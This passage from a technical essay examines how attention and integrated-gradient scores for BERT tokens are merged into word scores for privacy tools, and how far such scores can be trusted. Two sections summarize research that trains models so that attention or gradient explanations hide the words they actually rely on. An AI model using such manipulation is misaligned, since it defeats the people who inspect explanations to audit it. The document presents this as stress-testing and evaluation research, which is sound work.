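Attention and integrated gradients both give one score per token, but a privacy tool hides or replaces whole words. A word that is a single token, such as "terrible", already has one score. BERT's tokenizer might split "Kowalczyk" into four tokens, "ko", "##wal", "##cz" and "##yk", so the developer needs a rule for combining their scores into one.

### One surname under each rule

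In the earlier sentiment example, the IG scores had to sum to 0.38. Suppose "terrible" gets 0.20, the four pieces of the surname get 0.05, 0.12, −0.03 and 0.08, and the other tokens together get −0.04.

| Rule | "Kowalczyk" | "terrible" | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.22 | 0.20 | "Kowalczyk" |
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.20 | "terrible" |
| Maximum | 0.12 | 0.20 | "terrible" |
| First piece | 0.05 | 0.20 | "terrible" |

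Only the sum preserves completeness. With the mean, the scores would total 0.215 instead of 0.38. A variant of the maximum picks the score with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign. It also gives 0.12 here, but for pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 it gives −0.7, while the plain maximum gives 0.3.

Researchers often use the first piece when they need one BERT vector per word, as *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) does. In a late layer, the vector at "ko" can contain information from the other three pieces. But an IG score on the word embeddings covers only "ko" itself, so using only the first piece's score leaves out 0.17 of the surname's 0.22. Even for vectors, the first piece can be a poor choice. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine ways of combining pieces in two multilingual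 models, and the first piece did worst on tasks about the grammatical form of words.

### How splitting a word changes its score

If every token in a text scores 0.1, summing the scores of each word's pieces gives 0.4 for "Kowalczyk", which has four pieces, and 0.1 for "terrible", which has one. A word's score then depends only on its number of pieces. BERT's attention can be nearly this uniform in the CLS row of the last layer, which is very broad before fine-tuning. Summing those weights would rank words largely by how many pieces the tokenizer splits them into.

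The mean has the opposite fault. If one piece of the surname scores 0.40 and the other three score 0, the mean is 0.10, so the name ranks below an ordinary word that scores 0.15. Such uneven scores are plausible. *DePass* (2025), which proposes another attribution method, notes that scores can scatter across the pieces of a word and suggests that a high score on one piece may mark what triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

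The maximum handles both examples better, and *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) and *Learning to Explain* (2026) both use it. *Learning to Explain* says it does so to make evaluation independent of how the tokenizer splits words. The units being compared no longer depend on the splitting, but the scores still do, since every extra piece is another chance of a high score. If scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a one-piece word would average 0.5 and the highest score in a four-piece word would average 0.8.

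Whether to sum or average the scores of a word's pieces depends on how splitting the word changes the scores. Summing recovers the word's score if the pieces divide it, and averaging does if each piece gets the full score. IG is closer to the first case, because completeness fixes the total of the scores. Attention is in between. If ten tokens each receive 0.10 of the attention, and one is split into four pieces that each attract as much attention as any other token, each of the resulting 13 tokens receives 0.077. The split word's scores then have a sum of 0.31 and a mean of 0.077, compared with its original score of 0.10.

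### Why names are affected most

Tokenizers split most first names into several tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers used with large language models. Only 23,095 of the names, fewer than 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer. Frequent names were much more likely to be single tokens, and long names were less likely.

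These tokenizers were not BERT's, but *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found a similar pattern for older models. It counted how often 608 first names appear in Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, the texts on which Google pretrained BERT, and found that single-token names were generally more frequent than names split into several pieces.

If a word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores, a tool that hides high-scoring words will tend to hide rare names because they split into more pieces. The tool could get the same benefit by counting word pieces, without computing attention or gradients. Like that count, the sum also favours misspellings and technical terms, and it doesn't favour a surname like "Smith". If the score is the mean, a rare name like "Kowalczyk" can drop out of the top words even when one of its pieces strongly affects the output. If the tool hides low-scoring words instead, the sum exposes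 the rare name and the mean hides it.

The bias would also differ between groups of people. After adjusting for frequency and length, Nayeem and Rafiei found that names associated with Black Americans had 0.42 times the odds of being a single token, compared with names associated with White Americans, and Hispanic-associated names had 0.47 times the odds. The same tool could therefore protect two patients differently even if their names were equally common and the same length.

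### Attention to a word and attention from a word

An attention matrix has a row and a column for every token, so a word split into pieces has several of each. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's attention heads with grammatical annotations of newspaper text, where the tokenizer split about 8% of the words. For each split word, they summed the attention to its pieces and averaged the attention from them.

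A small example shows why they used two rules. Suppose the tokenizer splits the surname into only two pieces, and the text contains nothing else but "tremor":

| | to "tremor" | to "kowal" | to "##czyk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| from "tremor" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| from "kowal" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| from "##czyk" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The attention weight from "tremor" to the surname is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the other 0.5 goes to "tremor" itself. Averaging 0.3 and 0.2 would give 0.25, so the weights from "tremor" would sum to only 0.75. For attention from the surname, averaging the last two rows gives 0.3 to "tremor" and 0.7 to the surname itself, which sum to 1. Adding those rows would give 0.6 and 1.4, which sum to 2, twice the total for any other word.

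A list of attention received also depends on when the developer merges the pieces. If the developer merges them first, the column means of the resulting word table are 0.40 for "tremor" and 0.60 for "Kowalczyk". If the developer takes the column means first and then adds the surname's two scores, the results are 0.37 and 0.63. The second method gives each piece's outgoing attention equal weight in the mean, so a word split into two pieces counts twice. In this example, most of the attention from the surname's pieces goes to the surname itself, which raises its score.

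### Norms before or after merging

When a developer uses the norm of each token's 768 IG scores or gradients, merging the pieces before or after taking the norm can change the word's score. For example, if two pieces have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), averaging the vectors first gives (0, 0), which has a norm of 0. Taking the norms first gives 1 for each piece, so their average is 1.

The problem does not arise if the developer sums over the dimensions instead, because sums and averages can be taken in either order. Both orders give 0 here. With norms, averaging the vectors first never gives a higher score, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

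Privacy tools differ in how they combine the scores of a word's pieces. *The Fire Thief Is Also the Keeper* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2024) averages a word's gradient vectors and then takes the norm, to reduce the effect of the number of tokens. The budget experiments of Meisenbacher and colleagues take the norms first and then sum them.

Averaging the vectors first can overcorrect even if none of them cancel out. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other have an average of length √4/4 = 0.5. Unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to right angles, so a four-piece name could get half the score of a one-piece word whose gradient is just as long. Summing the norms instead would give the name four times the one-piece word's score, so the choice of procedure can change a split word's relative score by a factor of eight.

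### What common toolkits do

Developers rarely write these rules themselves. The table shows what four open-source toolkits would do with the surname's scores of 0.05, 0.12, −0.03 and 0.08.

| Toolkit | Default treatment of pieces | "Kowalczyk" |
|---|---|---|
| Inseq | Largest absolute value, sign kept | 0.12 |
| Interpreto | Mean | 0.055 |
| Captum | No merging | Four scores |
| ferret | No merging | Four scores |

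Inseq (2023) applies its default only when a user chooses to merge pieces. It then looks for the character "▁", which some tokenizers use to mark the start of a word. BERT's tokenizer instead marks pieces that continue a word with "##", so the user has to change two settings. Otherwise Inseq logs a warning and leaves the pieces separate.

*Interpreto* (2025) makes word scores the default because pieces and special tokens are hard to interpret. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page, the toolkit averages the scores of a word's pieces unless the user chooses the sum, maximum, minimum or signed maximum. Its default IG scores therefore lose completeness whenever a text contains a split word.

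Captum's tutorial *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* sums each token's IG scores over the embedding dimensions but doesn't combine the scores of word pieces. In its example, BERT's tokenizer splits "empower" into "em" and "##power". When the tutorial ranks tokens by the scores of their position embeddings, "##power" comes first with 0.5, and "em" is not in the top five. A tool that hid only those five tokens would hide "##power" but leave "em" visible.

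Ferret's source code also returns one score per token. By default, ferret then rescales the scores across tokens without changing their order. Anyone who builds a privacy tool on Captum or ferret has to add a merging rule, and two developers can easily pick different ones.

### Scoring the whole word at once

There is little direct evidence on how much the combining rule matters for BERT. Ács and colleagues showed that it matters for vectors, but they did not test attribution scores. The closest test of scores is on speech models. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), merging fine-grained scores into word scores never raised agreement between conditions above 0.6, although one would expect merging to smooth out small differences. Altering whole words in the audio and measuring the effect was much more reliable.

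For BERT, the equivalent is to mask all four pieces of the surname together and record the change in output. Masking them one at a time can miss most of the effect, because BERT can infer the name from the remaining pieces. If each single mask lowers the probability by 0.01 and all four together lower it by 0.10, the separate effects sum to only 0.04. Google's release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), describe a similar problem in pretraining. Predicting a masked piece was too easy when other pieces of the same word were visible, so Google trained new versions by always masking whole words.

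Captum supports this approach for generative models. In its tutorial's example, Llama 2's tokenizer can break "Palm" in "Palm Coast" into "Pal" and "m", and even the whole word "Palm" doesn't name the city without "Coast". Users can therefore define a word or phrase as one unit, but only for methods that remove or replace text. Captum's version of integrated gradients for these models accepts only tokens as units.

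The same question arises for the output of a generative model, because the target word may also be split into several pieces. The probability of producing the whole word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the ones before it. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) criticizes averaging these probabilities or taking their maximum, particularly when a researcher compares two words with different numbers of pieces. It adds that the product is still too high if the pieces could also begin a longer word, as "professor" begins "professors".

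### Matching tokens to words

A merging rule also needs a definition of a word. The simplest definition joins every token that starts with "##" to the one before it. But BERT's tokenizer first splits text at spaces and punctuation, and it doesn't mark those splits with "##". Google's notes show "Philammon's" as "phil ##am ##mon ' s", which this rule turns into three words. An e-mail address such as "marta.k@post.no" would become at least seven, although it is a direct identifier that a tool should treat as one word.

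Many privacy tools use a separate word splitter, whose words may not match BERT's. Some splitters divide "don't" into "do" and "n't", but BERT's tokenizer produces "don", an apostrophe and "t", so "don" overlaps both of the splitter's words. Meisenbacher and colleagues avoid this by using a pattern that also yields "don" and "t", and rejoin common contractions at the end. But their pattern treats an underscore as part of a word, while BERT treats it as punctuation, so a username like "marta_k" has no counterpart among BERT's words.

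In their published pseudocode, such a word gets a score of 0 because the program looks up scores by spelling. Accents could cause the same problem. They used BERT's uncased model, which turns "José" into "jose", so a lookup for "José" fails unless the tool also changes the original text the same way. Words beyond BERT's 512-token limit would also have no score.

Looking up scores by spelling also gives repeated words the same score. Attention and IG usually give two occurrences of "tremor" different scores, but a Python dictionary keyed by spelling keeps only the last score and returns it for both. With an uncased model, the patient's name and the verb in "Rose rose late" also share an entry.

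A safer method is to record where each word and piece starts and ends in the original text, as the text-processing toolkit Forte does. In the example sentence, "Kowalczyk" occupies characters 6 to 15, counting from 0, and its pieces occupy 6–8, 8–11, 11–13 and 13–15. A program can then assign each piece to the word that contains it, regardless of capital letters, accents or repetition. If a piece spans two words, as "don" does, the program can join the words before combining their scores.

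## Tests with planted clues, manipulated models and a theorem

Nobody knows how much each word of an ordinary text matters to BERT, so a word's score can't be checked against a correct answer. Different methods can also give opposite results for the same word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT sentiment classifier and a film-review sentence containing the name Eastwood. One method gave the name the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and IG put it in the middle. A privacy tool that hid only the highest-scoring word would have hidden the name with only one of the four methods.

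Agreement between methods is a poor test, as Neely and colleagues argued. A sensible-looking result is also a poor test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an image experiment in which most methods highlighted sensible-looking parts of a picture even when the model had learned from random labels and could only guess.

### Planted clues

Bastings and colleagues built the correct answer into the data. They invented tokens that occur in no real text, added them to the model's vocabulary, and inserted them into real texts so that they determined the label. If a model has learned the rule, a good method should rank these tokens first. There were three rules:

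- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They applied each rule to SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The artificial examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a model could not predict the label from that token alone.

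Two checks confirmed that the models used the clues. On test sets in which every text contained a clue, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Learning the clues hardly affected performance on ordinary texts, where BERT's average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The table gives each method's precision on BERT, which is the share of clue tokens it ranked at the top. Only the top token counts for the single-token rule, and the top two count for the other rules. The three figures in each cell are for SST-2, IMDb and the toxicity data. LIME masks many random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

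| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| IG, zeros | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| IG, PAD | 0.79 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.27 / 0.18 |
| IG, MASK | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
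| LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |

IG did best with MASK as the reference input, but even then it missed many of the clues. The IG figures in the table use the logit as the target output. Using the probability instead lowered IG's precision with MASK on the single-token rule from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.69 to 0.27 on the toxicity data. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

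The norm of the plain gradient was the best method, even though gradients vanish when the output saturates, as noted earlier. Saturation of the final probability shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so it can't change their order. For the same reason, the plain gradient ranks tokens identically whether the target is the logit or the probability.

Taking the mean of the same gradient instead of its norm lowered precision to about 0.4. This is expected in BERT, which normalizes each token's summed embedding by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same amount to all 768 numbers therefore doesn't change the result, so the 768 partial derivatives sum to zero and their mean contains only rounding error.

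These results don't show that a norm is also the right way to reduce IG scores to one number per token. Bastings and colleagues computed IG only with the sum, whereas Meisenbacher and colleagues use IG with a norm to score tokens in their budget experiments. Bastings and colleagues also did not test attention.

No method was best on both kinds of model. On an LSTM, the gradient norm found only about half of the clue tokens under the two-token rules. Multiplying the gradient by the input found all the single-token clues in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in context on IMDb. On BERT, it did no better than IG with zeros. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy. They recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token clues in BERT.

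I trust that recommendation for identifying decisive words but not for ranking all the words in a text. The planted tokens are rare and fully determine the label, whereas the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many words. Chaszczewicz warns that results on data with a known answer may not carry over to real data. The precision figures also come from a single training run for each model.

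### Deletion and insertion tests

The erasure tests described earlier, also called deletion tests, work on ordinary text. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made one of the broader early comparisons in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They masked tokens in steps of 10%, from none to all, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how quickly the classifier's performance fell. They combined this with four other measures, including agreement with words that people had marked as important.

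When Atanasova and colleagues used the norm, gradient times input on BERT averaged 0.80 over the five measures on an inference task, 0.68 on film reviews and 0.75 on tweets. When they used the mean, it averaged only 0.36, 0.43 and 0.31. Random scores averaged 0.20, 0.52 and 0.19, which is better than gradient times input with the mean on film reviews. The plain gradient did about equally well with the norm and the mean, probably because the software dropped the signs before averaging. Atanasova and colleagues did not test IG, and their averages mix faithfulness with plausibility because they include agreement with people.

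The main flaw of deletion tests, as Bastings and Filippova also warned, is that the probability may fall because the altered text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. LIME's results varied with the replacement token. On the token-in-context rule for SST-2, its precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token but 0.62 with MASK. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because fine-tuning included the unknown-word token but not MASK.

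*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) reports deletion tests of IG on three BERT-base classifiers trained to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One classifier received only the transcript, and another received the transcript inside a short prompt. The third used the same prompt but made its diagnosis by predicting a masked word, such as "healthy" or "dementia". The test set had 48 transcripts, half from people with dementia, and the researchers trained each classifier five times.

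They used IG to score how much each token raised the predicted probability of dementia. In the deletion test, they masked the highest-scoring tokens and recorded how far the probability fell. In the insertion test, they restored those tokens to a masked transcript and recorded how far it rose. Both numbers should be positive if the scores are faithful.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Deletion, top 5% | Deletion, top 20% | Insertion, top 5% | Insertion, top 20% |
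|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.808 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| Transcript in a prompt | 0.808 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Masked-word prediction | 0.829 | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.019 | −0.035 |

The most accurate classifier had the least faithful scores. Restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia made it slightly less likely to predict dementia. For the other two classifiers, the effects went in the expected direction, but the deletion effects were about as large as their standard deviation between training runs. Without a comparison with randomly chosen words, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the ranking.

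The insertion figures should also be read with caution. Under Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's definitions, masking a set of tokens and restoring them should give the same number. The reported numbers differ, so the insertion test probably started from a more heavily masked transcript.

IG scores may predict the effect of deleting a word better for the top-scoring words than for the rest. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared IG scores with the effects of ablating tokens in two generative models, a small Gemma 4 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have low scores, where noise matters more. This would matter more for a tool that divides a privacy budget among all the words than for one that hides only the top few.

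### Attention that hides what a model uses

Researchers can also test a score by training a model to make it misleading. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a classifier needed and trained it to pay them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

−λ log(1 − a),

where a is the total attention on the chosen words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 when a is 0, 2.3λ when a is 0.9, and grows without limit as a approaches 1.

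For BERT, they applied the penalty to the attention from CLS, averaged over the heads. They also blocked attention between the chosen words and the other words, so that information about the chosen words could not move into the other words' vectors. The table compares ordinary training with training under the stronger of two penalties.

| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy without them | Accuracy, ordinary / penalized | Attention on them, ordinary / penalized |
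|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% / 97.2% | 13.9% / under 0.001% |
| Gender in a biography | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% / 99.9% | 80.8% / under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, with an unrelated sentence added | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% / 90.6% | 59.0% / under 0.001% |
| Admission, from reference letters | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% / 75.2% | 2.6% / under 0.01% |

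The clearest case is the sentiment task, where the classifier could only guess without the review but was still right 90.6% of the time with almost no attention on it. Penalizing the head with the most attention on the chosen words gave similar results, so checking each head separately would not reveal the problem.

Pruthi and colleagues identified how simpler models did this. An LSTM passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. With its attention to gender words set to zero, it still identified the gender in more than 99% of biographies. A model with no encoder could not do this, but it made the embeddings of the gender words much longer, so a small weight on them still had an effect. BERT's SEP token shows the reverse pattern, with large attention weights on short vectors.

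The manipulation also misled people. Three graduate students looked at attention highlights from LSTMs that predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. On average, they rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

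These experiments avoid Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the 2019 tests with altered weights, because the trained models compute the misleading weights themselves. They show that a word can matter a great deal while receiving almost no attention. But ordinary training has no penalty that pushes a model toward such weights, so the experiments don't show how often this happens without one.

### Gradients that mislead

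Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) similarly manipulated gradients in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. Their method exploits the fact that a function can have tiny values but a steep slope. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a model's output would hardly change any prediction, but it could dominate the gradient.

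They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to give nearly equal outputs for every class but large gradients on chosen tokens. They then added its outputs to those of a fine-tuned BERT-base. They can also interleave the weights of the two networks to make a single model that runs on standard BERT-large code. The merged model predicted the same class as the original in 99% of sentiment texts and 98% of inference examples.

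The next table shows how often the top-scoring token was one that the facade promoted. The facade promoted either the first word of the text or its stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". The gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input.

| Task and promoted tokens | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | IG, original | IG, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
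| Sentiment, stop words | 13.9% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Inference, first word | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Inference, stop words | 5.1% | 79.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Question answering, first word | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

IG hardly changed, and its axioms help explain why. By linearity, the merged model's IG scores are the original model's scores plus the facade's. By completeness, the facade's scores sum to the change in its output, which is close to zero. In the sine example, the positive and negative slopes along the path cancel.

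This protection is incomplete, because scores that sum to zero don't all have to be zero. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients, IG ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentiment texts, but in only 5.6% of inference examples.

Wang and colleagues describe their method as a worst-case stress test, and it doesn't show that the gradients of an ordinary BERT are misleading. It matters in practice to anyone who uses a model from an untrusted source, because normal accuracy is no evidence that the word scores reflect how the model makes its predictions. Wang and colleagues recommend using several very different methods. Those that rely only on a model's outputs, such as LIME, are unaffected by this attack.

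### A theorem about small changes

IG's axioms protected it from the facade, but they also limit what its scores can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that IG scores are no more reliable than guessing for some questions about small changes to an input, such as whether the output rises when the input increases slightly.

The theorem has three conditions:

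- The attribution method is complete and linear. Here, linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input number, each number gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The reference input lies outside the small interval that the question is about.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that interval with simple straight-line behaviour outside it.

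IG and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, both meet the first condition. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the third. BERT is smooth rather than made of straight pieces, so it can meet the third condition only approximately.

A model with one input number is enough to show the main idea. Suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and we want to know whether the output rises or falls when the input increases slightly from 1. Model A is F(x) = x, so its output rises. Model B's output climbs in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching an output of 1 at x = 1.

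Both models go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so completeness gives both a score of 1. Someone who sees only this score cannot tell the models apart. If they answer "rising" with probability h, they are right with probability h for model A and 1 − h for model B. These probabilities always sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved the general result that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the number will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is independent of the number. The plain gradient gives the correct direction here, since it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, but it is reliable only for sufficiently small changes.

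The theorem's worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change would raise the output, and which features the output responded to most. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used text.

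IG may still be useful for estimating the effect of removing a word despite the theorem, because replacing a word with the reference input is a large change, outside the interval that the theorem covers. If the words had separate effects that added up, IG would give the effect of each replacement exactly. The theorem is more relevant to replacing "tremor" with a word that has a similar embedding, as tools based on metric differential privacy do.

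The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the task and test the model on it directly. To find out whether the output responds to a number, a researcher can try random values in the interval and run the model on each. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in the number, the interval has length δ, and a change of ε in the output counts as a response. The probability of detecting a response with n runs is then

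1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and reaching the same precision for ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The direct test of how much a classifier depends on the word "tremor" is to replace it with several plausible alternatives and record the outputs. For privacy, the direct test would be to hide the word and run an attack on the resulting text to see whether a reader can still identify the patient or learn the diagnosis.

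### Why methods disagree

Some disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six attribution methods on an older and a newer BERT-based classifier. One of its examples uses artificial sequences of full stops and commas, which have no meaning. IG treated positions more evenly than the plain gradient did, but it favoured full stops over commas.

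In the dementia study, IG and SHAP gave different results on real transcripts. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde took 20 tokens with the strongest average IG scores for or against dementia and compared those scores with SHAP scores for the masked-word classifier. Only 11 tokens had the same sign under both methods, about as many as expected by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.36. Both methods highlighted words from the picture, such as "reach" and "cookies", and conversational words such as "well". The SHAP scores came from one training run and the IG scores from five, which may explain part of the difference.

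Even a perfect method would rank words differently for different models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and equally good models use them differently. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

Suppose "Marta" and "Kowalczyk" always occur together in the training data, and one classifier learns to use the first name while another, equally accurate, uses the surname. Any method that gives the same ranking for both classifiers must either rank the names wrongly for one of the classifiers or leave the names tied. A tie would do no harm in a privacy tool, which could protect both names.

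## Dividing a privacy budget by attention and gradients

A privacy tool can add noise to every content word and use word scores only to decide how much each word gets. The document's total privacy budget ε stays fixed, and a word with a larger share of it gets less noise. Meisenbacher and colleagues tried this in 2025 with five linguistic scores, giving a smaller ε to words with higher scores. When they left out individual scores, they found that the named-entity score mattered.

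In May 2026, Meisenbacher and colleagues tested another set of scores, including attention weights and integrated gradients from BERT. Neither is based on detecting names or private facts.

In *Analysis of Text Decomposition and Privacy Distribution Techniques in Text Privatization* (2025), the master's thesis behind the 2026 experiments, Kleinert justifies uneven splits by noting that nouns usually carry more sensitive information than articles. In the abstract, Kleinert makes the slightly different objection that a uniform split treats all words as equally sensitive, although content words often carry far more information than function words. Lee, a co-author of the 2025 paper, had assumed in an earlier thesis that words carrying more information are more likely to deserve protection.

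These arguments include little evidence that words carrying more information are also more sensitive. They mainly justify treating nouns differently from words such as "the", but the experiments never add noise to words of the latter kind. The scores therefore only have to distinguish between content words, such as "terrible" and "tremor", and the arguments are of little help with that.

### From word scores to noise

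Suppose the text is "Marta Kowalczyk from Røros has a terrible tremor" and the total budget is 8. Both methods use BERT-base without fine-tuning, so there is no classifier to predict a class.

The attention method averages BERT's attention weights over heads, layers and tokens to get one score per token. The gradient method uses Captum to compute integrated gradients and takes the L2 norm of each token's 768 attributions. Both methods then add up the scores of each word's pieces and drop CLS and SEP.

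The remaining steps are the same for both measures. The program sets the scores of stopwords (here "from", "has" and "a") to zero, divides each of the other scores by their total, and multiplies each result by ε. The table shows this calculation for invented scores.

| Word | Attention score | Share of ε | Gradient score | Share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta" | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| "Kowalczyk" | 0.10 | 2.58 | 1.8 | 2.88 |
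| "Røros" | 0.08 | 2.06 | 1.2 | 1.92 |
| "terrible" | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| "tremor" | 0.05 | 1.29 | 0.7 | 1.12 |

"Kowalczyk" gets the largest share in both cases because the program adds up the scores of its four pieces. Each piece has an average attention score of 0.025, less than the score for "Marta".

The program then applies Feyisetan and colleagues' mechanism to embeddings from a separate word2vec model, not to BERT's. Each embedding has 300 numbers, so the average length of the noise is 300/ε. With the attention split, the average is 116 for "Kowalczyk" and 291 for "Marta". Dividing the budget equally among the five content words would give each an ε of 1.6 and an average noise length of 188.

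The program can also treat a phrase as a single unit with its own embedding, giving it the sum of its words' budgets. If "Marta Kowalczyk" were one unit, it would get 1.03 + 2.58 = 3.61. Kleinert lists this as a limitation because longer phrases tend to get a larger ε and so less noise.

### Do important words get more noise or less?

Meisenbacher and colleagues state that more important words should get a lower ε. Kleinert's slides illustrate this by dividing a total budget of 14 across a 14-word sentence about riding a bicycle. "Life" gets 0.37 and "moving" gets 0.40, while "a" gets 2.01.

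The split in the table above does the opposite, giving the word with the highest score the most ε and therefore the least noise. To reverse this, the program would have to invert the scores first. The published pseudocode has an option that does this by replacing each score with the sum of the highest and lowest scores minus that score. With inversion, the attention split would give "Kowalczyk" an ε of 0.82 and "terrible" 2.05.

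However, Meisenbacher and colleagues report inverting only the scores from KeyBERT, a program that finds keywords by comparing embeddings. They also tested YAKE, which finds keywords from text statistics and needs no inversion because it gives better keywords lower scores. For attention, they describe distributing the budget in proportion to the scores, and they don't mention inverting the scores for integrated gradients either. They may have used the inversion option for both methods without reporting it.

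The results don't show whether the attention and gradient experiments gave more protection to the influential words or to the others. Slightly more names and other identifiers survived with the attention split than with a uniform split, as one would expect if important words got less noise. But more identifiers also survived with KeyBERT, whose scores were inverted so that important words got more noise. Any uneven split might have this effect, because a word with a very large share of the budget often comes out unchanged.

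### Other open details

The attention pseudocode takes a mean over "tokens", which is ambiguous because both the rows and the columns of the matrix are tokens after averaging over heads and layers. If the program uses row means, which are the same for every token, a word's score depends only on its number of pieces. If "Kowalczyk" has four pieces, "Røros" has three and the other three words have one each, the budget of 8 would be split into 3.2 for the surname, 2.4 for the town and 0.8 for each of the other words.

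The pseudocode does not specify which embeddings to use for integrated gradients. If the program uses embeddings that already include the position and segment vectors as input embeddings, the standard implementation adds those vectors again. Using only the word embeddings would avoid this.

The pseudocode doesn't specify a reference input either. Captum defaults to zeros, which generally did worse than masks in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT.

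The uniform split used for comparison is also ambiguous. Meisenbacher and colleagues define it as ε divided by the number of words, which may or may not include stopwords. If it does, each content word in the example gets 1 instead of 1.6, and the remaining 3 goes unused. The attention split would then have a larger effective budget than the uniform split, although both have the same nominal total.

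### A target that is almost constant

The choice of target output is a more fundamental problem for the gradient method. The program averages BERT's final vectors over all tokens, then sums the 768 numbers in the resulting vector. Meisenbacher and colleagues do not analyse this sum, but the formula for BERT's last operation shows that it contains very little information about the text.

That operation is layer normalization, which BERT also applies to its embeddings. It turns 768 numbers z₁, …, z₇₆₈ with mean μ and standard deviation σ into the following, where gₖ is a learned gain and bₖ a learned offset:

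hₖ = gₖ(zₖ − μ)/σ + bₖ.

Suppose all the gains have the same value g. The sum of the final vector is then

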